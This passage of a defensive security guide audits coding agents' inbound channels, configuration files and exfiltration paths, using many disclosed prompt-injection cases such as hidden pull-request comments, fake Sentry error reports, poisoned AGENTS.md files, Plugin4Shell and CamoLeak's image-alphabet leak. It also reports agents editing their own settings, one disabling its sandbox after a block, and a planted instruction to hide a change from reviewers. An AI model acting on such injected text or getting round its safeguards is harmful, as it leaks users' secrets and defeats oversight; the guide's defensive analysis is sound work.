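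The payload was stored outside the repository, but the repository did contain the script that fetched text from an outside server and ran it as a command. A careful reviewer would object to that script whatever the server returned, so Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they claim that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. They are right that the agent did not object, but they report only a demonstration and give no success rate.

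### Issues and pull requests

The Azure DevOps case shows how much can depend on a single field. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with pull requests, build pipelines, wikis and work items, using the permissions of whoever runs the agent. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) reports an attack on this server that Manifold Security disclosed in July 2026.

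The channel was the description of a pull request. Descriptions can include HTML comments, which the website doesn't display but the server passes to the agent, so the agent can receive instructions that a reviewer doesn't see. In Manifold's demonstration, a contributor to one project opened a pull request with a hidden comment, and a reviewer asked an agent to review the request. The agent started a pipeline in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor wasn't allowed to open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read it. The attack worked with both Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot CLI.

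Microsoft's server already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which wraps wiki pages and build logs in markers meant to make the model treat them as data. The tool that fetches a pull request didn't use it, and The Hacker News confirmed that this was still the case on July 21. Spotlighting only labels text, so it might not have stopped the attack, but the omission is a good reason to list fields separately. A single entry such as "Azure DevOps: untrusted, marked as data" would have hidden the fact that pull request text, which an outsider could most easily write, was not marked.

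The demonstration required the reviewer to have more access than the attacker and the agent to run tools without asking for approval. Manifold considers the difference in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than contributors. Approval prompts might have helped, because a reviewer could have wondered why reading a pull request required a pipeline run in another project. With automated reviews, no one has the chance to question the request.

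Some users of the server had recognised the general risk. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report or work item, and notes that administrators can limit the server to certain areas, such as repositories but not wikis. Turning off an area that the task doesn't need removes all its fields from the list. The problem also occurs on GitHub, where text in issues has led agents to leak private repositories.

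### Email and calendar entries

The best-known email attack is EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw in Schneider's example, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's email, documents and chats. The attacker emailed an employee instructions that read as though they were for the employee and never mentioned an AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

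When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search could select the email and put it in the same context as confidential company material. The email's instructions then led Copilot to put some of that material into an image's address, and the employee's browser sent the data out by loading the image. Aim also described how an attacker could make Copilot more likely to find the email by writing a long message that covered many likely subjects. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

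The attacker needed only an email address to write to, and a search brought the message in automatically. No one had to see it first, so the attacker didn't need to hide the text. A mailbox connector can therefore bring in any message that a search returns, including spam that staff would delete unread.

Calendar entries also belong on the list of inbound channels. An outsider can write the title, description and location of an invitation, and some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them. An agent asked to summarise the day's meetings would read all of that text.

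### Web pages

An agent can reach a hostile page without anyone giving it the address. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* mentions two ways, a search result and a harmless-looking link in a document. In the test, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, visited a page that used "ClickFix", a trick scammers developed to persuade people to copy commands from a website into their own terminal. The agent copied the commands and ran them on the first try.

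An approved website may contain text that its owner didn't write. A documentation site may allow comments, and a forum consists mostly of users' posts. If the booking company let its agent fetch pages only from a well-known programming forum, anyone could still open an account and post an answer there.

### Error reports, logs and alerts

Like server logs, other monitoring data often contains text from visitors. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet calls the technique "agentjacking".

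A website that uses Sentry includes a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key can submit reports but can't read any, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. That was a reasonable decision when only people read the reports. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out how the attack proceeds:

1. The attacker copies the key from the website's code.
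2. The attacker submits a fake error, with formatting that imitates Sentry's own advice on how to fix a problem.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors.
4. The agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server and receives the fake advice along with the real data.
5. The agent runs the command in the fake advice, with the developer's privileges.

The inbound channel was the error report, which the MCP server delivered. The server was neither malicious nor compromised, so a team that vetted only the server would have approved it.

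Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This is strong evidence that the channel works, although Tenet sells protection for agents.

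Its larger figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, is much weaker evidence because it only counts organisations with a valid key that anyone can use to submit errors. It doesn't show that they connect Sentry to an agent or allow the agent to run commands. SC Media reports that Sentry added a content filter after Tenet contacted it on June 3. The filter may block known wording, but anyone with the key can still write to the channel.

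In August, Tenet extended the idea to other monitoring tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a suspicious web request, it copies the request word for word into a log. An attacker can therefore write to the log by sending a request the firewall is sure to block. In Tenet's test, an agent reviewing the blocked requests followed instructions planted in the log and changed the company's DNS settings, a change that can redirect its web traffic and email. This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the set-up Cloudflare recommends. Tenet also found more than 2,700 public keys for Datadog, another monitoring service, which an attacker could use to plant a fake alert.

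Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable is doubtful. Cloudflare runs in 42% of them and Datadog in 48%, but a company is exposed to this attack only if an agent reads the logs and can also act on them. The firewall example is still useful for an inventory, because it is easy to overlook that text from a blocked request can reach an agent through the logs.

### Tool descriptions and results

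An MCP server delivers both tool results and tool descriptions. Results arrive when the agent calls a tool, and most people would think to list them. Descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it, usually enter the context as soon as someone connects the server, so the agent can read a hostile description without ever calling the tool.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration that Invariant Labs, a security company, published in April 2025. A user had connected two servers, a legitimate one for WhatsApp and one that offered a random fact of the day. The second server's description was harmless at first but later changed to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so the attack didn't depend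 on approval for the hostile one.

A description from one server can influence how the agent uses another server's tools, so every server belongs on the list for the whole session. Descriptions can also change after someone has checked them, so the company should save a copy of each one and compare it with the current version from time to time.

It is unclear how many MCP servers have hostile descriptions. *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reports that the security company Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined. That figure is high enough to justify checking any server before connecting it, but "security problems" can include much more than hostile descriptions.

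### Memory and messages from other agents

Some agents save notes between sessions, such as a project's preferred test command or a summary of past work. If a hostile issue influences one session and the agent saves a note about it, later sessions may load that note automatically. The note then looks like the agent's own knowledge, with no link to the issue's author. It lasts until somebody deletes it, whereas an injection in ordinary content typically lasts for one session. Dehghantanha lists writable memory as the precondition for such attacks, which can change an agent's goals or leave a back door.

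Search indexes pose a similar problem. Dehghantanha cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer an agent's answers. An attacker who adds a document today may affect the answer to a question someone asks in six months.

Messages from other agents can also obscure where their content came from. In the Sentry part of Tenet's August research, the fake report went first to Seer, Sentry's own AI, which repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and the coding agent trusted it. The inventory should therefore give another agent's output the same trust level as the least trustworthy content that agent may have read, and the same rule works for memory.

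The booking company's agent works alone and keeps no notes, so the table has no row for messages from other agents or for the agent's own notes. But later sessions read the code comments and commit messages it leaves in the repository. A developer's review is the main protection against hostile text reaching a later session that way.

### The booking company's list

The team's first version has eight rows:

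| Channel | Who can write to it | Does a person see it first? | When the agent reads it | Can it hide text from people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The developer | Yes | At the start | Only if the developer pastes something in |
| Repository files | Staff, and outsiders through pull requests | Usually, once merged; not always on other branches | When it opens or searches them | Yes, in long test files or old commits |
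| Instruction and settings files | The same people | Often not | Automatically, at the start | Yes |
| Issue and pull-request text | Anyone with a free account | Often the description, less often the whole thread | When a developer assigns an issue or asks for a review | Yes, in HTML comments |
| Email | Anyone with an email address | Sometimes | When it searches the mailbox | Yes, in HTML messages |
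| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | Rarely | When it follows a link or search result | Yes, in text the browser doesn't display |
| Packages | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | Rarely | During installation, after errors, or when it opens the code | Yes, in files that nobody opens |
| Third-party MCP server | The firm that runs it, anyone who breaks into it, and the authors of the documentation it returns | Rarely | Descriptions automatically, results after each call | Yes, in descriptions that the developer never sees in full |

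Seven of the eight rows can carry an outsider's text. The exception is the user's prompt, but only if the team doesn't count other people's text that the user pastes in. If a developer pastes in a customer's complaint, the complaint belongs in the email row.

Issue text and email are the easiest channels for a stranger to use, but only issue text is essential to the agent's task. Instruction and settings files are harder to reach, but the agent reads them before the developer types anything.

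Some rows will need splitting. The MCP row combines three groups of authors, and the company has a contract with only one of them. The issue row includes attachments and screenshots, which the team may want to handle differently from text.

### Channels that are easy to miss

No one seems to have measured which channels teams miss most often, but the cases above suggest some likely ones. Each leaves signs that a team can look for:

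- Minor fields, such as titles, hidden comments and filenames. A nonsense word from the test issue appears in the transcript, although no row covers the field it came from.
- Command output, including error messages. The agent runs a command that the developer never mentioned, and the transcript shows that the idea came from the output of the command before it.
- Tool descriptions. The agent's behaviour changes after an MCP server updates, even though nobody at the company changed any settings.
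- Monitoring data. When the team asks who can write to the channel, someone answers with the name of a product, such as "Sentry" or "the firewall", instead of a group of people.
- Memory and other agents. The answer to the same question is "our own agent", and nobody can say what that agent had read.
- Automatic triggers. The log contains sessions that no developer remembers starting.

A transcript won't show every inbound channel. In the 0DIN demonstration, it would have shown the setup command and its two lines of output, but not the DNS record that caused the harm. To find such channels, the company also needs a record of which programs ran on the laptop and which servers they contacted.

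## Instruction, settings and plugin files

Some files an agent loads can change what the agent is allowed to do. A comment on the issue tracker can only influence the model's decisions, but a settings file can let the agent run commands without asking, or make the harness start a program before the developer has typed anything. Such a file belongs on the lists of both inbound channels and permissions. A file that connects an MCP server also belongs on the list of outbound paths, because the agent sends requests to that server.

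Instruction, settings and plugin files need a separate review because they can change the agent's permissions, which affect the risk from every channel in the session. An attacker who changes a settings file can make the issue tracker, the mailbox and every web page more dangerous at once.

### Four kinds of file

Instruction files (such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md) contain guidance in ordinary language, like how to run the tests or which coding style to use. The harness adds them to the context at the start of a session, and the model treats them as guidance from the project's owners. An attacker who writes one still depends on the model to follow the malicious instructions, which it may refuse to do.

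Settings files work differently because the harness acts on them, not the model. They can list commands that the agent may run without approval. They can also contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as the start of a session, so even a careful model offers no protection against a malicious hook. ETN describes a flaw, now fixed, that Check Point found in Claude Code. A setting hidden in a project's settings file ran an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Code editors have similar files, and attackers already use them. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file in a folder disguised as a coding challenge. The editor reads the file when someone opens the folder, and security engines failed to flag it for several days.

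An MCP server definition gives a server's name and how to reach it. For a local server, the definition includes a command that starts a program, so whoever writes it chooses a program that will run on the laptop. The server's tool descriptions then enter the model's context.

Plugins and skills can combine all of this. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions for one task, which may also include scripts and reference documents. A plugin packages skills with MCP server definitions. According to Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published a common plugin format in August 2026. Red Hat (2026) points out that users agree to install a plugin but not to each script and server it brings, all of which run with the user's full permissions.

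### What loads when

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep these files in different places. The main ones are:

| Kind | Claude Code | Codex | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session | AGENTS.md, from several locations | The model |
| Settings | `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | `~/.codex/config.toml`, for the whole computer | The harness |
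| MCP server definitions | `.mcp.json` in the project | Entries in `config.toml` | The harness, then the model |
| Plugins and skills | After installation, with automatic updates by default | After installation, with automatic updates by default | Both |

A team shouldn't rely on a published list of these files, including this one, because sources differ. Origin reports that Codex merges AGENTS.md files from several locations, including one in the user's home folder that it loads in every session. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) compares six harnesses and lists only one file for Codex, the AGENTS.md in a project's top folder. Madatha calls the comparison approximate and warns that the formats change quickly.

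When two settings files conflict, the harness applies a precedence rule, which the team can look up in the documentation for its installed version. When two instruction files conflict, the outcome depends at least partly on the model, because the harness merges all the text into one context. The booking company can test both cases. For settings, it can allow a harmless command in one file, forbid it in the other, and see whether the command runs. For instructions, it can add harmless contradictions to the global and project files, such as a different word to end every reply with, and see which one the agent follows.

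The authority behind a file depends mostly on its location. The developer normally controls the files in their home folder. A file in the repository has the authority of whoever got it merged, but if the developer has switched to a stranger's branch, the stranger may have written the file. Claude Code's folder-trust prompt covers project settings and MCP files, though The Hacker News (2026) notes that an ordinary README doesn't trigger the prompt.

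The person who added a file may not have written it. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a sample of 10,008 public repositories and found that about 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. In three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. If the booking company copied its instruction file from a popular template, someone should check what the template's author put in it.

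Other files can determine which settings the harness reads. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes a flaw that Check Point reported in August 2025. An ordinary environment file could point Codex to a settings folder in the same repository, and Codex would then start the MCP servers defined there without asking. If someone later replaced a harmless command with a malicious one, Codex didn't check again. OpenAI fixed the flaw in 13 days. A search for AGENTS.md and similar names would not have found the environment file.

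### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported an attack through an instruction file outside any code repository. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The researchers traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how it got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

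The researchers then tried to reproduce the attack by opening Codex in the Downloads folder and giving it a task. In most tests, they replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. The file was 13 KB of mundane engineering guidelines, which seems to have helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

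Codex changed its own settings before it installed anything. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* identifies the settings file as `~/.codex/config.toml`, which applies to the whole computer. Every later session, in any project, therefore loaded the attacker's server.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, in which they asked the agent to save a setting, supposedly for a company gateway, that would send its model requests to their server. Claude Code did so about 50% of the time. Each request included the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account without running any code on the laptop. The setting applied only to that folder, but the next time Claude Code started there, the server could pose as the model and issue commands that would run without the sandbox that normally isolates them.

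Clubic gives 50% as the success rate of the whole attack, whereas Help Net Security gives it as the success rate of the settings change. Help Net Security also reports that code ran during the same session in about a fifth of tests. The disagreement may not matter much, since a developer who returned to the folder would connect to the attacker's server anyway.

The rates for Codex and Claude Code come from different attacks, so they can't be compared directly. A real attacker wrote the Codex file to install a package, while the researchers wrote the Claude Code file to redirect traffic. Help Net Security gives no trial counts for either. Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the figures don't show that it is about half as likely as Codex to fall for the same attack.

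Running an agent in Downloads seems common, since about half of Forever's customers do it at least sometimes, but Forever monitors agents, so its customers may not be typical. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. I think that's true of reading the file, but not of the settings change that followed.

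 A harness could refuse to let the model edit the harness's own settings, or require a person's approval every time.

### When the agent can edit its own settings

If an agent can write to its own settings, one successful injection can add a server, a command or a permission that the attacker can use in every later session, and the transcripts of those sessions may contain no trace of the injected text. Agents can often do this by default because their job is to edit files in the project, and a shell with the developer's privileges can also change files in the home folder.

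Instruction files can also make an attack persist between sessions. Vaughan (2026) summarises a University of Washington study that tested Claude Code and Codex with four models. Attacks planted in memory and instruction files succeeded more often than injections from outside content. The most capable models refused to carry out the planted instruction but left it in the file, where it would remain for the next session.

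Malicious text that stays in a file gives the attacker another attempt in every session. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 sessions would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses an instruction once is likely to refuse it again. If a transcript shows that the agent refused a strange instruction, somebody should still find the text and delete it.

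Settings can also become looser without an attacker's instruction. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code, the harness saves the approved command, including any password in it, in the project's local settings file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Help Net Security reports that in Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked a command and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so.

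Packages can also write to these files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack in which a malicious library detected that it was running inside Codex and created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a long delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for the reviewer. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library, whose author can already run code. That is fair for a library that ships with the product, but less convincing for a tool that developers use only for testing, because the instruction file lets the tool's author alter code that customers will install.

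*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that adds start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings. The hooks can remain after the developer uninstalls the malicious package, because they are stored outside it.

### Plugin4Shell and version pinning

A plugin's author can change its code after a marketplace has reviewed it. Pinning is meant to keep such changes from reaching users. The marketplace's catalogue records a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent should install only that snapshot.

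*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a disclosure published in September by the security company AIR, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. In the first three, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash, and Git would select the branch instead. Gemini CLI had a variant with the same result. The agent then reported a normal installation of the pinned version. The fix is to compare the code on disk with the pin and stop if they don't match.

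Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach computers that already had the plugin, without any action by the user.

The attack also depended on where the plugin's code was stored. GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this restriction in response to the disclosure, and that the researchers objected that Copilot also supports repositories elsewhere. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, a computer was exposed only if it had a plugin from a host that allows such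 names. AIR says the flaw affected millions of agents, but it sells protection for plugins and so benefits from a high estimate.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI with Codex 0.146.0. As of September 18, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of patching it. For *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Digital Matters checked these claims against the vendors' own pages and found the fix mentioned in Codex's changelog but not in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179. It found no CVE. A company that waits for a security notice might therefore not know that it needs to update, as with OpenCode's sign-in flaw.

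Even when pinning works, it guarantees only that the code is the version the marketplace chose. It doesn't show that the code is safe or that anyone reviewed the new version when the pin moved. It also doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads while it runs, or what a remote MCP server returns. In the 0DIN demonstration, a pin on the repository would not have covered the DNS record.

Some plugins have no pin. Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins as having neither version pinning nor content hashes, so each installation fetches the newest code. This seems to contradict AIR, but each account can be true of a different marketplace, because a catalogue can pin a plugin but doesn't have to. The booking company should therefore check whether the catalogue entry for each plugin it uses includes a pin.

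The share of published skills that are malicious is hard to estimate. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Snyk's figure includes exposed secrets as well as malware, while the later count omits unconfirmed malicious skills. The true share is probably between the two, and much closer to the lower one. But a malicious skill is likely to work once someone installs it. Vaughan reports a study of 2,826 adversarial skill files in which attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code.

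### The audit

An audit of these files answers four questions, and a team can test each answer:

1. Which files does the agent load? Search the project, the home folder, the Downloads folder and the plugin folders for the known names. Then record which files the harness opens when it starts, since a search will miss a file with an unfamiliar name.
2. Who can write each file? Include outsiders with pull requests, plugin authors and any package that runs code during installation. For the Downloads folder, include every website that a developer or an agent visits.
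3. Can the agent write it? Ask the agent to add a harmless comment to each file, first with its editing tool and then through the shell. A block on one may not cover the other.
4. Does a change take effect without fresh approval? Make a harmless change by hand, start a new session and see whether the harness asks. Repeat this after switching to another branch and after a plugin update.

The team should also read the files. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* passes on Forever's advice to look for commands, proxies and server addresses that nobody at the company added. A changed address for the model provider is especially serious, because everything the agent reads may then go to someone else. If the team finds one, it should correct the setting and replace the login token.

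### The booking company's files

Suppose the company runs this audit on its public repository and on one developer's laptop. The developer has installed a plugin that drafts release notes. The results might look like this:

| File | Who can write it | Can the agent write it? | Does a change need fresh approval? | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Staff, and outsiders on their own branches | Yes | No | Inbound |
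| Project settings | The same people | Yes | No, once the developer has trusted the folder | Inbound, permissions |
| Project MCP definition | The same people | Yes | Yes, for a new server, but not for a changed command | All three |
| Personal settings | The developer, and any program that runs under their account | Yes, through the shell | No | Inbound, permissions |
| Release-notes plugin | Its author, and anyone who takes over its repository | Yes, through the shell | No, because it updates automatically | All three |

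The personal settings file is the most urgent problem. The team's first list of inbound channels covered only repository files, and a change to the personal settings would affect the agent's work in all 12 repositories without appearing in a code review. The agent does not need to edit the settings file, so the company should prevent it from doing so.

*Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends protecting the project files with a rule on the code-hosting service that requires named reviewers to approve any change. The reviews would probably take little time, since 58% of the configuration files in Madatha's sample had never changed since being added, although some of those files were new. The rule protects only the merged version, so a developer should also check the list of changed files on the service's website before switching to an outsider's branch. If the list includes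 an instruction, settings or MCP file, the developer can review the pull request there without starting the agent.

The plugin is easier to deal with. The company publishes only a few releases a year, and the agent can draft release notes from an ordinary prompt, so the developer can uninstall it.

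## Listing the outbound paths

An outbound path is any route by which data the agent can read may reach someone outside its intended audience. A tool provides such a path if it can put bytes the agent chooses where an outsider can see them, whatever the tool's stated purpose. If asked how data could leave, the booking company's developers would probably name email and the team chat, because those tools exist to send things, but they might not name the tool that fetches web pages.

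Who counts as an outsider depends on the data. In Manifold's attack on Azure DevOps, the contents of a confidential wiki page never left Microsoft's service, but a contributor who wasn't allowed to open the page could read them in a pull request comment. The comment was therefore an outbound path.

### How a read request sends data

Fetching a web page can send data out, because the model writes the page's address and the agent's computer sends it to the site. Suppose a hostile comment on the issue tracker asks the agent to check a compatibility page on an outside site, and to add the contents of the server's settings file to the end of the address as a "project identifier". The site normally logs the whole address, so the attacker can read the settings in the log even if the page doesn't exist.

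Many web servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters, so a password or an API key fits easily in one. A one-megabyte file, encoded as plain text, would take roughly 170 requests to send.

Forbidding the agent to write its own URLs slows data leaks but doesn't stop them. Suppose the agent may only follow links that already appear on a page, and the attacker's page has 64 links. With each request, the attacker sees which link the agent chose and gains log₂ 64 = 6 bits. That is enough for one character of a typical key, so 40 requests in the right order would spell out a 40-character key.

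A tool labelled read-only may still reveal data, because the label covers only what the tool can change. The "openWorld" annotation that Microsoft is adding to its Azure DevOps tools is more useful for listing outbound paths, since it marks the tools that deal with outside parties.

### The procedure

The outbound list takes four steps:

1. Go through the tools and mark every argument that the model fills in and another computer receives. Addresses are the obvious case, but search terms, package names, form fields and filenames also count.
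2. Add whatever the harness and its interface send without a tool call, such as requests to the model provider, images in the agent's replies and file previews.
3. Add everything the agent writes that somebody else may read later, including commits, shared documents and build logs.
4. Compare the list with a record of real traffic and real posts.

Each entry should list the destinations the agent can reach, who can read data there, how much data the path can carry, and whether a person must act before anything leaves. Volume matters because a path that carries one character at a time can leak a key but is too slow to copy a repository. Approval only helps if the person can see the data being sent. A developer who approves "fetch the documentation page" may see only the first line of the address and miss the encoded text after it.

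### Web requests, the shell and name lookups

A tool that only fetches web pages sends out the addresses it requests. An agent that controls a browser can also fill in forms, and it can post as the user on any site for which the browser holds the user's login. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agent-controlled browsers, including leaks of data from one site to another, and attributes them to inadequate isolation. Web developers built defences to keep one site's data away from another, but an agent that reads both sites in one context can carry the data across.

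A shell with network access is the broadest path. It can upload whole folders to any server, using whatever programs are on the machine. Coding agents often ask the user before running a command but exempt some commands as safe, so the list needs to include those commands too. According to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, Claude Code's exemptions were so broad that an attacker could get the agent to read a file and send its contents over the network without a confirmation prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

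Name lookups are easy to forget because they happen before a connection opens. To find a server, a computer looks up its numerical address in the domain name system. If the name belongs to an attacker's domain, the lookup reaches a name server that the attacker runs, and the name itself can contain data. A name can have up to 253 characters, so one lookup can carry a key. If a firewall blocks the connection afterwards, the data has already left. The 0DIN demonstration used the domain name system in the other direction, to deliver a command to the laptop.

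### Messages and public posts

Email can reach anyone with an address and carry many megabytes in attachments. It matters whether the connector can send email or only prepare drafts, because a draft stays in the company until a person sends it.

The team chat can leak data even though only staff read it. Many chat services fetch the page behind a link to show a preview. If the agent posts a link with data in its address, the chat service may send that data to the linked site before anyone clicks.

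Comments on a public issue tracker have the widest audience, and an attacker who opened the issue has good reason to watch the thread. The GitLost attack leaked data through a public comment. Automated runs can also leak data through their logs, since build logs on a public repository are usually public. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions a demonstration against agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft running in GitHub's automation service. Instructions hidden in pull request data got the agents to reveal API keys and access tokens.

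Commits need separate treatment because teams often assume that code review covers them. When an agent pushes a branch to a public repository, anyone can read it immediately, before any review. Deleting a secret in a later commit doesn't remove it from the history. The booking company's rule that a developer reviews each change protects the product from bad code, but it protects secrets only if the review happens before the push.

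### What a list of allowed destinations achieves

Many harnesses and firewalls can restrict an agent to a list of approved sites. This is well worth doing because it stops the simplest attack, in which the agent sends data straight to a server the attacker owns. The attacker then has to get the data out through an approved site. The restriction also makes the traffic log short enough for someone to read.

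However, a list of allowed sites controls which sites the agent contacts, not who can read what it sends there. Suppose the booking company allows its code-hosting service, a package registry and a programming forum. Anyone can open an account on all three. The agent reads from and posts to the same hosts, so a list of host names can't allow reading while blocking posting. Removing the agent's own permission to post may not be enough either, because an attacker can include a key to their own account in the hostile text. The agent could then upload files to that account and leave no trace in the company's account.

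Before approving a site, the team should therefore find out three things:

- Can a stranger post there, or receive posts there? If so, the site remains an outbound path.
- Can a stranger see visitors' requests? On some hosting platforms, the owner of a page can see which addresses people asked for.
- Does the site fetch other addresses on request? Translation services and image proxies do, so allowing one of them can amount to allowing the whole web.

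A vendor's documentation site with no comments or public search page does well on all three. The vendor can still read the requests, but this is usually acceptable.

The list also works only where something enforces it. A restriction on the shell may not cover DNS lookups or the desktop application that displays the agent's replies. Restrictions can also have bugs. Cybernews reports that a researcher accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox that could have let an attacker get around its limits.

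### CamoLeak

In EchoLeak, the browser sent data out by loading an image. CamoLeak used the same kind of path on GitHub, where a list of allowed destinations should have blocked it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that a company researcher found the flaw in June 2025 in Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub's website. The company rated its severity 9.6 out of 10.

The inbound channel was a hidden comment in a pull request description. Copilot Chat used the permissions of the user who asked the question, so an attacker's comment could direct it to that user's private repositories. In an early test, Copilot Chat encoded private content in a link, and the data left when the user clicked it.

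The researcher wanted a path that didn't require the user to click anything. GitHub told browsers to load images only from its own domains, so they wouldn't load one from the attacker's server. But GitHub also runs Camo, a proxy that fetches outside images so that project pages can show them. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, and an assistant can't sign a new address containing stolen text.

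The attack got around the signature in four steps:

1. The researcher prepared one invisible image address for every letter and symbol, and had GitHub sign each of them through its ordinary service for formatting text.
2. The hidden comment contained this signed alphabet, with a request to write out certain private content as a row of images.
3. Copilot Chat read the content and arranged the images to match it.
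4. The reader's browser loaded each image through Camo, and the order of the requests on the researcher's server spelled out the text.

In the demonstration, this leaked the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project. The researcher also got Copilot to search a victim's code for a cloud access key and send out the result. Each image leaks only one character, so the path suits keys and short passages.

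Every part of GitHub's defence worked as designed. The browser contacted only GitHub, and Camo fetched only signed addresses. The signatures proved that GitHub had approved the images but did not cover the order in which the assistant would use them.

To fix the flaw, GitHub stopped displaying all images in Copilot Chat, and it reported the fix in place as of August 14, 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public disclosure to October 8. The OECD's monitor classes the case as an incident that led to harm, but Legit Security describes only its own demonstration and gives no sign that a criminal used the flaw.

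Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898* describes how the Codex desktop app for macOS automatically loaded outside images in the model's replies. A hostile tool result could lead the model to write an image address containing API keys or source code, and the app would send that data when it loaded the image, without the user clicking anything. Rapid7 knows of no attacks that used this flaw. A company can test for this path in a minute by asking its agent to display an image from a server the company owns and checking that server's log for the request.

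### File previews and SneakPeek

A file preview can be a more powerful path than an image, because an HTML file can contain a program. The security company Noma found a flaw, called SneakPeek, in the Claude Code Desktop pane that displays HTML files after the agent reads or edits them. According to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*, the pane blocked scripts in files below 256 KB. It saved larger files to disk and opened them from there, and neither the block on scripts nor the filter on local files worked properly for those files.

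In Noma's example, a public repository contains ordinary code and a test coverage report, a kind of file that is often large and that nobody reads line by line. A developer asks Claude to review the report. When the pane displays it, a script inside reads files elsewhere on the laptop and sends them to the attacker, and no permission prompt appears. The files it can reach include SSH keys (which give access to servers), cloud credentials, and tokens for GitHub and the npm package registry.

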